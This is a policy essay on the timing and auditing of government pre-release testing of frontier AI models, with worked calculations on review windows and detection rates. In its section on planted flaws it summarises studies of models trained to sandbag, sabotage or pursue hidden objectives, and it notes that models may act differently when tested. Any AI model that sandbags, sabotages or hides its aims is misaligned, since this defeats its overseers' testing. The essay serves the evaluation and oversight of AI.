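Two governments can share the work of testing models, but on 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, "because they're American companies", and described this as the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

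Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. The company said that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to expand access. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, notes that this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. If the policy really covered every new model, either it was recent or the government had not enforced it before.

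On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request, so American developers could again give the British institute early access. Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters, whose story ran in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The public knows about both the request and its reversal mainly from press reports, and the White House gave no detailed explanation of either.

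### Testing in sequence or in parallel

The American security argument has some merit. If a model can find serious flaws in software, each extra organisation with access adds to the risk of a leak, and officials may want to repair their own systems first. But they could make those repairs with a head start of a few days. They don't need to finish every test, including those for biological misuse, before British testers begin.

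If each institute needs 30 days, testing in sequence makes the developer wait 60 days instead of 30. If the developer allows only 30 days in total, each institute gets 15. The second institute would probably lose the most time, because any delay in the first review shortens the second. The American request would also have made the better-funded British institute wait for a much smaller American centre, although the NSA's involvement reduces that imbalance.

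A second review team has an advantage if the first shares its results. It can skip the routine tests and spend its time on surprising findings, much as patent examiners did better when they had a European search report. Without shared results, the second team may repeat the first team's work.

Two teams working in parallel can also duplicate each other's tests, and the developer has to support both at once. They can avoid some of the duplication by dividing the work, so that one team might concentrate on classified cyber tests while the other tries to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse. Some overlap is useful for the most serious risks. If each team has a 60% chance of finding a particular flaw and their methods are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 84%. If both run the same tests, that chance may be little higher than 60%.

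The two institutes have already published joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so parallel work is practical. A sensible arrangement would give American officials a short head start when they can name a system that needs protection. Both teams would then test at the same time and exchange results halfway through. During a surge, the institutes could also divide the models between them, and each government could still run its own checks on any model that concerned it.

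## A worked example: one AI model under different review windows

The 30-day window in Executive Order 14409 came out of a negotiation. A source told Axios that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, had secured the shorter window and the voluntary framework while others pushed for mandatory testing (Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026)). A calculation can show how much testing fits in each window, though it can't replace that kind of negotiation.

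The example below follows one AI model through windows of 14, 30 and 90 days. Every input is illustrative, so the comparisons between designs are more useful than any single percentage.

### The chance of finding a hazard in time

Suppose an AI model has one serious hazard, such as an ability to break into a common type of server. Each day, testers who haven't found it yet have the same small chance of doing so. If the search takes m days on average, the chance that they find the hazard within T days is

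1 − exp(−T/m)

where exp(−T/m) is the chance that they are still looking after T days. With an average of 60 days, they have about a 1.7% chance on each day of the search. They have an even chance of success by day 42, well before the average, because a few very long searches pull the average up.

The table compares three hazards: a fast one that a standard test soon reveals, a medium one that takes expert probing to find, and a slow one that appears only when someone combines several of the model's abilities in an unusual way.

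| Average time to find the hazard | Found within 14 days | Found within 30 days | Found within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days (fast) | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 days (medium) | 61% | 86% | nearly 100% |
| 60 days (slow) | 21% | 39% | 78% |

The choice of window hardly matters for the fast hazard. For the medium hazard, most of the benefit comes from extending the window from 14 days to 30. Only the slow hazard gives a strong reason to extend it from 30 days to 90.

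Officials won't know in advance which kind of hazard they are facing. If all three are equally likely, testers find the hazard 60% of the time in 14 days, 75% in 30 and 92% in 90. Extending the review from 30 days to 90 therefore adds about as much as extending it from 14 to 30. By day 30, about four in five of the hazards still undetected are slow ones, so a team that finds a lot in the first two weeks is unlikely to keep up that pace.

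### What a clean result means

Now suppose that 200 out of every 1,000 AI models have the slow hazard. In 30 days, testers find it in 79 of them. They find nothing in the other 921 models, but 121 of those have the hazard. A model with a clean result after 30 days therefore still has a 13% chance of having the hazard, down from 20% before testing. The chance is about 17% after 14 days and 5% after 90 days. Reducing it to 1% would take more than six months of testing.

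Finding no problems in 14 days is therefore almost no evidence about slow hazards, but it is excellent evidence against fast ones. If 20% of models had the fast hazard instead of the slow one, a model with no problems found after 14 days would have about a 0.2% chance of having it. A report of only "no serious problems found" hides this difference.

The answer also depends on the starting estimate. An official who began at 10% would put the chance of the slow hazard at only 6% after 30 clean days. *Dynamic Stochastic Learning in Regulatory Optimization* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2007) studies regulators who watch for rare harms, using the same formula for the chance of seeing none. It concludes that regulators make more mistakes about rarer harms because a bad first guess is easier to make and has larger effects when the event is rare. Slow hazards in AI present the same problem, since a month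 of testing does little to correct an optimistic guess.

### The best single length

To choose a length, officials also need to compare the cost of waiting with the cost of missing a hazard. Let c be the cost of one day's delay, L the cost of releasing a model with an undiscovered hazard, and p the chance that the hazard is there. The total expected cost of a window of T days is

cT + pL·exp(−T/m)

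One more day of testing costs c and saves (pL/m)·exp(−T/m), which is the chance of finding the hazard that day multiplied by the loss avoided. The saving shrinks as the window gets longer. The best length, T*, is the point where it has fallen to c:

T* = m·ln(pL/(mc))

If pL is no more than mc, even the first day costs more than it saves, and the best length is zero.

L is easiest to measure in days of delay. A value of 600 means that officials would accept 600 days of delay, spread over many models, to prevent one miss. If there is a 20% chance that the model has the slow hazard, the best review length is about 42 days when L is 600 and about 97 days when L is 1,500.

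| Window | Expected cost if a miss equals 600 days of delay | Expected cost if a miss equals 1,500 days of delay |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 120 | 300 |
| 14 days | 109 | 252 |
| 30 days | 103 | 212 |
| 90 days | 117 | 157 |

If a miss is as bad as 600 days of delay (L = 600), a 30-day window is worse than the ideal 42-day one by the equivalent of only one day of delay, so there is little point in arguing about whether the limit should be 30 or 40 days. The value of L matters much more. Of the three windows, 14 days is better than 30 if L is below about 430, and 90 days is best if L is above about 780. Two officials who agree entirely about how testing works could therefore reasonably want very different windows if they disagree about L.

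Hazards that take longer to find don't always justify longer reviews. If missing a hazard is as bad as 600 days of delay, the best review length rises from 11 days for the fast hazard to 31 for the medium one and 42 for the slow one. But the best length drops to 18 days for a hazard that takes 100 days to find, and to zero for one that takes 120 days or more, because a day of testing has too little chance of finding such a hazard to justify the delay. A government worried about very slow hazards would get more from better testing methods, or from monitoring after release, than from a longer review.

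The loss also depends on whether anyone can undo the release. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models drug approval as irreversible, because recalling a dangerous drug doesn't restore the agency's reputation. A developer can withdraw an AI model that runs on its own servers. Suppose that option makes a missed hazard as bad as 300 days of delay instead of 1,500. The best review length for the slow hazard then falls from 97 days to zero, while the medium hazard would still justify about 21 days. For a downloadable model, the figure would stay at 1,500 because the developer can't withdraw copies people already have.

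### One long window or two stages

A single review window delays every model equally, whether or not it looks worrying. The alternative is a short review for all models and a longer one for a few, as in American merger control.

Suppose officials can allow an average delay of 45 days. If they review every model for 45 days, they find 53% of slow hazards. They could instead review every model for 30 days and then flag a quarter of them for another 60 days, which also averages 45 days (30 + 60/4).

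Suppose the flagged quarter includes 70% of the hazardous models that testers haven't yet caught. Testers find 39% of the slow hazards in the first stage, which leaves 61%. They look at 70% of these again and find 63% of them in the extra 60 days:

0.39 + (0.61 × 0.70 × 0.63) ≈ 0.66

The two-stage design therefore finds about 66% of slow hazards. If 20 of 100 models are hazardous, it finds about 13 of them, while the single window finds between 10 and 11.

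This advantage depends on how well officials choose which models to flag. If they picked a quarter at random, they would find only about 49% of the hazards, which is worse than the single window. They need to flag at least 35% of the uncaught hazardous models to do better. That seems achievable if those models show early signs, such as nearly completing a difficult attack, but is less likely if they look ordinary on day 30.

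The two-stage design is also harder on the developers of flagged models, who wait 90 days in total. About two-thirds of those models don't have the hazard. The calculation gives each day of delay the same weight, but three months may hurt a company more than three times as much as one month, particularly if a rival launches in the meantime.

### Three models and one team

If three models arrive together instead of one, and the team divides its time equally, each gets the equivalent of 10 days of work within the 30-day window. The chance of finding a slow hazard in each model falls from 39% to about 15%. For a medium hazard it falls from 86% to 49%, but for a fast one it stays above 96%. Standard test results would look almost as reassuring as usual, even though the team had given up much of the work that finds harder problems. Similar time pressure may explain the extra side effects that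 Cohen and colleagues found among drugs approved during surges.

If one model is more than about 1.65 times as likely as the others to have a slow hazard, the team finds the most slow hazards by spending all 30 days on that model instead of dividing the time equally. Even after 30 days of searching, the chance of finding a slow hazard the next day has fallen by only 39%, so the riskier model is still the better place to look. In practice, the team might spend a few days running fast tests on all three models and then concentrate on the most worrying one.

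### What the calculation leaves out

Some hazards will never turn up in testing, however long it lasts. They may depend on a tool that doesn't exist yet, or the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A report on software testing from NIST, the American standards institute, quotes a similar warning by the computer scientist David Parnas and colleagues that testing can show that a program has bugs but, except in toy problems, can't show that it has none.

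If testing could never find a third of the slow hazards, the share found in 90 days would fall from 78% to 52%. After a clean 90-day review, the chance of a hazard would be 11% instead of 5%, and no amount of further testing could bring it below about 8%. If missing a hazard is as bad as 600 days of delay, the best review length would fall from 42 days to 17, because extra time wouldn't help find those hazards.

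The formula also assumes that finding a hazard prevents the loss, but officials can't block a release under the order. An agency therefore has a weaker case for a longer review if developers don't act on its findings. If developers fixed only half of the slow hazards that testers reported, the best review length would fall from 42 days to zero, or from 97 days to 55 if a miss were worth 1,500.

The calculation counts a hazard found on day 29 the same as one found on day 2, even though the developer has only one day to fix the later one before the window closes. It also leaves out false alarms, which take up the developer's time and may make its engineers slower to believe the next report.

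Assuming a constant daily chance of finding the slow hazard overstates the chance of finding it, especially in short windows. If testers need 10 days to get their access and software working, a 14-day window leaves them 4 days to search, and the chance of finding the hazard falls from 21% to 6%. In a 90-day window, it falls only from 78% to 74%. Work done before the window opens is therefore most valuable when the window is short.

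Better tools or more staff can partly substitute for a longer review. If they halve the average search from 60 days to 30, reviewers with a 30-day window find 63% of slow hazards instead of 39%. Doubling the window to 60 days would achieve the same result, but would delay the release by another 30 days. Doubling the number of testers doesn't necessarily halve the search, though, because testers may duplicate each other's work and some experiments take a fixed time regardless of staffing.

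### Letting the results decide when to stop

Officials could end a review once the evidence is good enough, instead of fixing its length in advance. This would avoid finishing a long test of a product that is already obviously bad, or obviously better than anyone hoped. The statistician Abraham Wald explained how to do this in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) describes a rule for when to stop testing, for a case where approval is good in one state of the world and harmful in another. After each result, the tester updates the estimated chance of the good state, approves if it has reached an upper limit, rejects if it has fallen to a lower one, and otherwise keeps testing. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that when the choice is between two simple hypotheses, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations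 on average than Wald's version of this test.

In the example of the slow hazard, the rule is simple. Testers stop if they find the hazard, and otherwise they stop once the chance that it is still there has fallen to mc/L. If a miss equals 600 days of delay, that limit is 60 ÷ 600, or 10%. Starting from 20%, it takes 49 clean days to get there. (The answer is longer than 42 days because testers no longer have to sit out the rest of the window after a find.)

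But officials could work out those 49 days before testing started, so this is nearly a fixed window. It takes about 46 days on average and finds 56% of slow hazards, compared with 53% for a fixed window of the same average length.

The rule does much better when AI models differ in risk and officials can tell them apart. Suppose a third of models have a 5% chance of the slow hazard, a third have a 15% chance and a third have a 40% chance. With the same limit of 10%, the safest group needs no slow tests, the middle group gets 28 days and the riskiest gets 108. The average is 45 days, even if every model waits out its planned time, and testers find 65% of the hazards. If the risk ratings were worthless, officials would in effect be assigning the 0, 28 and 108 days at random, and testers would find only 40% of the hazards, compared with 53% under a fixed 45-day window.

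A stopping rule also helps when the results so far indicate what remains to be found. Software testers often have this advantage because programs contain many bugs. In a version of the problem that the NIST report attributes to Starr, a proofreader paid by the hour looks for typing errors. The proofreader should stop once the number of errors left falls to the daily cost of searching times the average time to find an error, divided by the value of finding one. This is the same limit as mc/L above, applied to a number of errors instead of a chance.

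Dalal and Mallows extended the rule to software in 1988. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016), a short note on their work, applies it to simulated data for a program with 1,250 bugs, each of which takes an average of about 50 days to find. If catching a bug before release saves a fifth of the cost of a day's testing, then under the rule testers stop after 82 days, when they have found 989 bugs and estimate that 261 are left. If each catch saved the cost of a full day's testing, they would continue until about 52 were left.

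For AI, this approach works better for testing safeguards than for finding rare dangerous abilities. If experts are still finding new ways around a model's safeguards every day in the fourth week, there are probably many more, but if they have stopped finding new ones, few may remain. A rare dangerous ability may be a single hidden hazard, which leaves testers with no earlier finds to learn from.

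Even for ordinary software, the rule depends on assumptions that may not hold. Starr's version assumes that testers find errors independently of each other, that fixing one error never creates another, and that everyone knows the costs. Dalal and Mallows dropped several such assumptions, for instance by letting bugs cluster and differ in cost, but the NIST report calls the full version "dauntingly complex to implement".

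It also offers a much simpler rule, which is to stop at the first failure or after 149 passes in a row. A run of 149 passes makes testers 95% confident that the software passes more than 98% of the time. AI testers could use this rule for a fixed collection of known attacks. They would learn much less from it about a determined attacker, who doesn't choose methods at random and needs only one that works.

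### Why a flexible rule can go wrong

In Wald's model, the tester pays for the tests, makes the decision and bears the consequences. In a government review, different people usually fill these roles, so a flexible rule can perform worse than it does in the model.

Henry and Ottaviani analyze a case in which a company pays for research and profits from approval, and an official decides whether to approve the product. An official who can always ask for more evidence sets the standard too high, because the company bears the cost. The company then gives up too early on products that might have proved good. Both sides do better if the official commits in advance to a somewhat more lenient standard, because the company is then willing to do more research.

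They also compare this with letting the company decide when to stop its research and request approval once. If research and delay cost nothing, the company gets too many harmful products approved, while an official with a fixed standard makes no mistakes. Once research or delay is expensive enough, letting the company control the research can be better overall. This is only weak support for the American arrangement for AI, because the official in their model can still refuse the request. Their measure of welfare also counts only the company and the official, so it includes harm to the public only as far as the official cares about it.

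In Carpenter's model, the regulator does the research and makes the decision, and approves a product only once the benefit of approval exceeds both the expected danger and the value of waiting to learn more. The value of waiting shrinks as evidence builds up. Companies with many earlier applications get faster decisions because the regulator starts out less uncertain about them. This can happen even when a familiar company has a worse safety record than average and the regulator has no wish to favour it. Under a stopping rule for AI, a new developer might therefore wait longer than OpenAI or Google for approval of an equally safe model, a disparity that a fixed window avoids.

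Adding a reward for speed creates a different problem. In *The Downside of Deadlines*, Carpenter and Grimmer (2009) give the regulator in a similar model a bonus for approving a product before a set date. The regulator then needs less evidence until that date and suddenly needs more after it. As a result, approvals come faster, more of them are mistaken, and none happen for a period just after the deadline. A later deadline doesn't solve the problem in their model, because the lower standard then applies for longer. However, the bonus is only for approvals, whereas the FDA can also meet its deadlines by sending an application back.

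The size of the reward is hard to get right. In their simulations, mistaken approvals hardly increased while the reward was small, then rose steeply over a narrow range. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine that doubling a deadline penalty could quadruple the error or worse (*Prescription for Error?*, 2008). A legislature that tried a mild penalty and saw no harm might double it and cause far more errors. Still, in their earlier paper, Carpenter and Grimmer accept that a deadline can do more good than harm if it speeds up enough good products. That paper also leaves out queues, so it doesn't show what happens when several cases compete for the same staff.

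Officials who want a stopping rule for AI should therefore say before testing starts what evidence will be enough, and set a maximum length for the tests so that they can't keep asking for more. A fixed window is the better choice if they can't tell risky models from safe ones by the end of the first stage. Under the present order, they could apply a stopping rule freely only within the 30 days, because any longer test would need the developer's consent.

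## How to tell whether the clock is lowering quality

Whatever rule ends the tests, officials will want to know whether the time limit is making testers miss problems. To judge that, they need to know what the testers examined, found and missed, not what share of reports arrived on time. These details are hard to reconstruct years later if nobody wrote them down.

### Records to keep from the first day

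Much of the argument over the FDA's deadlines came down to poor records. An AI review body can avoid this by recording the following for every model, including any that the developer withdraws:

- The dates when the developer first submitted the model, when the submission was complete, when the clock paused and restarted (and why), and when the review ended. The total should run from the first submission, so that a refiled model doesn't look like a quick case.
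- The date of each finding and the date when testers told the developer about it. A report signed on day 30 may contain nothing that testers learned after day 12.
- The tests planned, the tests finished, and the reason for dropping any of the others. Officials should lock the plan before testing starts, or someone could later trim it to match what the team managed to do.
- The staff hours spent on each model and each kind of test.
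- Serious problems found after release, who found them, and whether the version that officials tested had them too.

The hardest problem in the drug studies is that difficult cases tend to finish late even if nobody rushes. An early rating would help with this. Testers could also record how worrying the model looks on, say, day 5, and auditors could later compare reviews that ended near the deadline with others that had the same early rating.

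To find problems that appear after release, officials could start with the incident reports that California requires from developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) treats such reports as evidence for future policy. But developers only have to report serious incidents, so officials would also need to collect findings from outside researchers.

### Why counting later problems takes too long

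In Carpenter's revised data, 15% of drugs approved near the deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of the rest. An AI review body would need many years to detect a gap of that size.

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference if it is real, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. The number of cases needed in each group is roughly

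(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 137

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for that false alarm rate and that power. A slightly more careful formula gives 140. Two groups of 140 make 280 reviews, which takes 14 years at 20 reviews a year.

Even that assumes half the reviews end near the deadline. If only 28% did, as in the drug data, it would take about 16 to 20 years, depending on the formula. If the body checked after five years, with 50 reviews in each group, it would have slightly less than a 40% chance of detecting the gap. The observed gap would also need to be at least about 12 points to be statistically significant, so any significant result would overstate the true difference of 10 points.

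By then the models, the tests and most of the staff would have changed, so the first reviews would be little help in judging the latest ones.

### Giving reviewers models with planted flaws

A faster check is to give reviewers test models, each with a planted flaw, and record what share of the flaws they have found by each day. The organisers already know what the flaws are, so they can see what reviewers missed without waiting for a model to cause harm.

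Suppose testers find 12 of 30 planted flaws, or 40%. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.18

or 18 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 22% and 58%. This is enough to show that a team misses a good many flaws, but not to detect a modest decline. If the team found 40% one year and 25% the next, with 30 flaws each time, the fall could easily be due to chance.

The daily figures can help officials choose the length of the window. If testers find 11 flaws by day 14 and only one more by day 30, the second half of the window does little to uncover flaws of that kind. To learn whether a longer window would help, officials could ask for a verdict on day 30 and then let the team continue to day 60. Without the day-30 verdict, testers might work more slowly.

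Thirty exercises of 30 days each would take more time than a year's real reviews. Officials could instead plant five different flaws in each of six models and spread the work over two years. The margin would be somewhat wider than 18 points, because one careless or unusually skilled team would affect five results at once.

Several groups have already run exercises like this. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model trained to pursue a hidden aim. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. Testers may therefore have a low find rate because they lack access rather than time.

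*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise most relevant to time limits, which involved Britain's AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on tests. Another team had 160 person-hours to identify those two. It correctly flagged one of them but also flagged all three harmless models, and it was confident that the other flawed model was the only one fit for release.

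The testers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, which can reveal hidden abilities. This time they judged two of the five correctly. They didn't have time to try retraining on every model and test. A later analysis, by people who already knew the answers, suggests that the remaining runs would probably have exposed the flawed model the testers missed and cleared one of the harmless ones. This is the clearest published sign that a time limit can make AI testers miss a flaw. Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models (counting five from a practice round) and one team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

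Testers did much better in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). A researcher at Anthropic had two hours to judge five models, three of them trained to sabotage the company's work, and got all five right. But an automated system had already produced about 2,100 test conversations, and nobody had trained the models to hide their sabotage. The system's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its tests had also produced clear evidence against the other two, but the average scores didn't show it. A human found it by reading the most suspicious conversations. Testers who run short of time and skip this reading could report every test as complete and still miss the sabotage.

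AI agents can run exercises like these in much larger numbers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and in 58.0% with its best extra tool. With that tool, it succeeded in up to 87% of runs on models trained on written descriptions of the behaviour, but the tool helped much less with models trained on examples of it. Officials who compare detection rates from year to year should therefore use the same mix of planted flaws each time.

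They should also use many different flaws instead of repeating a few, because some are much harder to detect than others. With ordinary chat access, the agent in *AuditBench* recognised one behaviour in 60 of 64 runs and another in only 17 of 64. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) shows the same problem on a smaller scale, in models that predict medical outcomes. The AI auditor found most of the flaws in all three of its runs but missed one every time, so extra runs added little information. A review body should also seal its list of planted flaws, as the researchers did in that study, to make it harder for anyone to adjust the answers afterwards.

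Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than real ones, so reviewers who find 40% of planted flaws don't necessarily catch 40% of real ones. The rate is more useful for comparing review windows, methods and years. Testers may also try harder if they know the review is an exercise. To reduce this effect, officials could plant a flaw in a copy of a real model, if the developer agrees, and send it through the normal review.

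### Testing after the window closes

A second team can look for real flaws by continuing to test some models after the official review ends. It should choose the models at random, because a sample of the most worrying ones would make the official review look worse than it was. The team also needs an exact copy of the version that officials tested, and the developer's consent for any access that the public doesn't have.

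If officials follow up five models a year and find serious flaws in two, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. They will learn more from the details of each miss than from the rate. If the test that exposed the flaw was in the original plan but the first team dropped it, the window was probably too short or the team too small. If the second team needed a technique nobody had thought of, a few more days might not have helped.

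The second team should start without reading the first team's conclusions, so that it doesn't pick up the same blind spots. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a theoretical paper, measures a second reviewer by its chance of catching a fault the first one missed.

In later work on ChatGPT Agent, experts at the American testing centre found two flaws that they first thought were useless to an attacker, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the AI agent and produced an attack that worked about half the time. If their report had been due after the first analysis, they might have listed both flaws as harmless.

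Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until after the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards between rounds of testing. OpenAI says ongoing testing like this can be more valuable than a single test before release.

A raw count of flaws found after release can mislead, because flaws can turn up even after long testing, as happened with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the American government, the British institute and others had tested the model's safeguards for thousands of hours. Within three days of the model's release, the American government had learned that Amazon researchers could get round the safeguards, which led to the export controls.

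This was a miss in that earlier testing hadn't prevented it, but it may not have been serious. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities. The method had also produced one working demonstration of an attack, which every other model Anthropic tried could reproduce.

Officials therefore need to score how serious a flaw is before counting it as a failure of the review. Anthropic is drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its criteria are how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy the method is to obtain. These are sensible, but a developer has an interest in low scores, so the second team should do the scoring.

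### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

Some signs of time pressure appear much sooner than harm does. If reports were equally likely to arrive on any day of a 30-day window, about three out of 20 would arrive in the last five days. Eight or more would arrive then by chance only about 1% of the time, so one year of records could reveal strong bunching near the deadline. But bunching doesn't prove careless work, and the other signs also have innocent explanations.

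| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reports bunch in the last few days | Testers use the whole window because extra tests are useful | When testers ran their tests and made their findings, not when they signed the report |
| Testers drop more of the planned tests | An earlier result made the tests unnecessary | Whether they recorded that reason at the time, and what happens when a second team runs a few of the dropped tests |
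| Reports get shorter | Testers found less, or adopted a standard format | Whether an outsider can repeat a result using only the report |
| Officials ask for more conditions in the last days | The developer offered fixes after seeing the findings | Whether each condition answers a dated finding, and whether anyone tested it |

Officials should look at which tests the team dropped as well as how many. Suppose a team finishes 36 of 40 planned tests, a completion rate of 90%. If the four it dropped were the only ones that needed outside experts, they may have accounted for half the planned staff hours.

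These signs are stronger evidence when they occur together. If late reports also have more dropped tests, and a second team finds more flaws in the models they cover than in others with the same early rating, time pressure is the most likely explanation. Officials could then add staff or shorten the list of tests before asking for a longer review period.

### Checking for false objections

An audit that counts only missed flaws will always favour more testing, and testers could get a perfect score by flagging every model. Each planted-flaw exercise should therefore include some harmless models, and officials should report both the share of flaws found and the share of harmless models flagged. In the first round run by Taylor and colleagues, testers found one of the two flaws and flagged all three harmless models.

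Officials can compare the flaws found in follow-up testing with the delay needed to catch them before release. Suppose a second team tests ten models for another 30 days each and finds one serious flaw. Extending the official reviews by 30 days would have caught that flaw before release, but delayed the ten models by a combined 300 days. A longer time limit makes sense only if missing such a flaw would be worse than the delay.

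A separate team should also review a sample of the models that officials delayed or restricted. It should try to reproduce the problem officials found and check whether models already available can do the same thing. If they can, keeping one model off the market probably prevents little harm.

By this test, the 18 days of export controls on Fable 5 may have been a false objection. But the comparison with other models comes from Anthropic, and the government hasn't published evidence that would let outsiders check it. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the government relied on verbal evidence and that there was no report of an expert-led evaluation. A short written record, even a classified one, would at least let an auditor judge whether the objection was reasonable when officials made it.

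An objection can affect a model even after the delay ends. Anthropic says the filter it added to end the dispute blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A review body should measure both how well a fix blocks the reported method and how many harmless requests it stops before calling it a success.

Developers can be too cautious without any pressure from officials. In August, Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's separate biology safeguards, which had often switched users to a weaker model when they asked ordinary health questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer of these switches in the company's tests. That figure alone doesn't show whether dangerous requests now get through more often, so auditors would need to test for both unnecessary switches and missed dangerous requests.

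### What officials can publish and who can audit them

The American cyber threshold is classified, but a review body could still publish aggregate figures each year, as CFIUS does. These could cover the number of reviews, how long they took from first submission, pauses, staff hours, and the number of tests planned and finished. The body could also publish the overall results of planted-flaw exercises and follow-up testing.

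It should withhold the threshold, the results for particular models, and the kinds of flaws that testers tend to miss, which would be useful to an attacker. With only a few models a year, even a total could identify a developer. Officials could combine two years of figures or publish them after a delay, and give the full records to auditors with security clearance.

Some tests need less secrecy. Britain's institute has published its methods and findings from testing whether four models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research. The report, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), also discloses that the institute could read the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of GPT-5. Any review body could publish such limits on its access without revealing a secret threshold.

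Outside auditors matter even more in the United States because the director of the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that nobody outside can catch errors. It proposes assessments by federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, with the government making the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money.

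They depend on government agencies, though, including some whose work they would be checking, so they may be better suited to building the planted-flaw models and running the follow-up tests than to judging the agencies' performance. The Government Accountability Office could judge performance, since it has already examined CFIUS and the EPA. It would need the right to see the original test plans and AI specialists with security clearances.

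An inspector general could also survey the testers anonymously, as health department inspectors did at the FDA in 2003. The inspector general could ask them which tests they would have run with another week, and whether anyone had pressed them to soften a finding or find a reason for delay.
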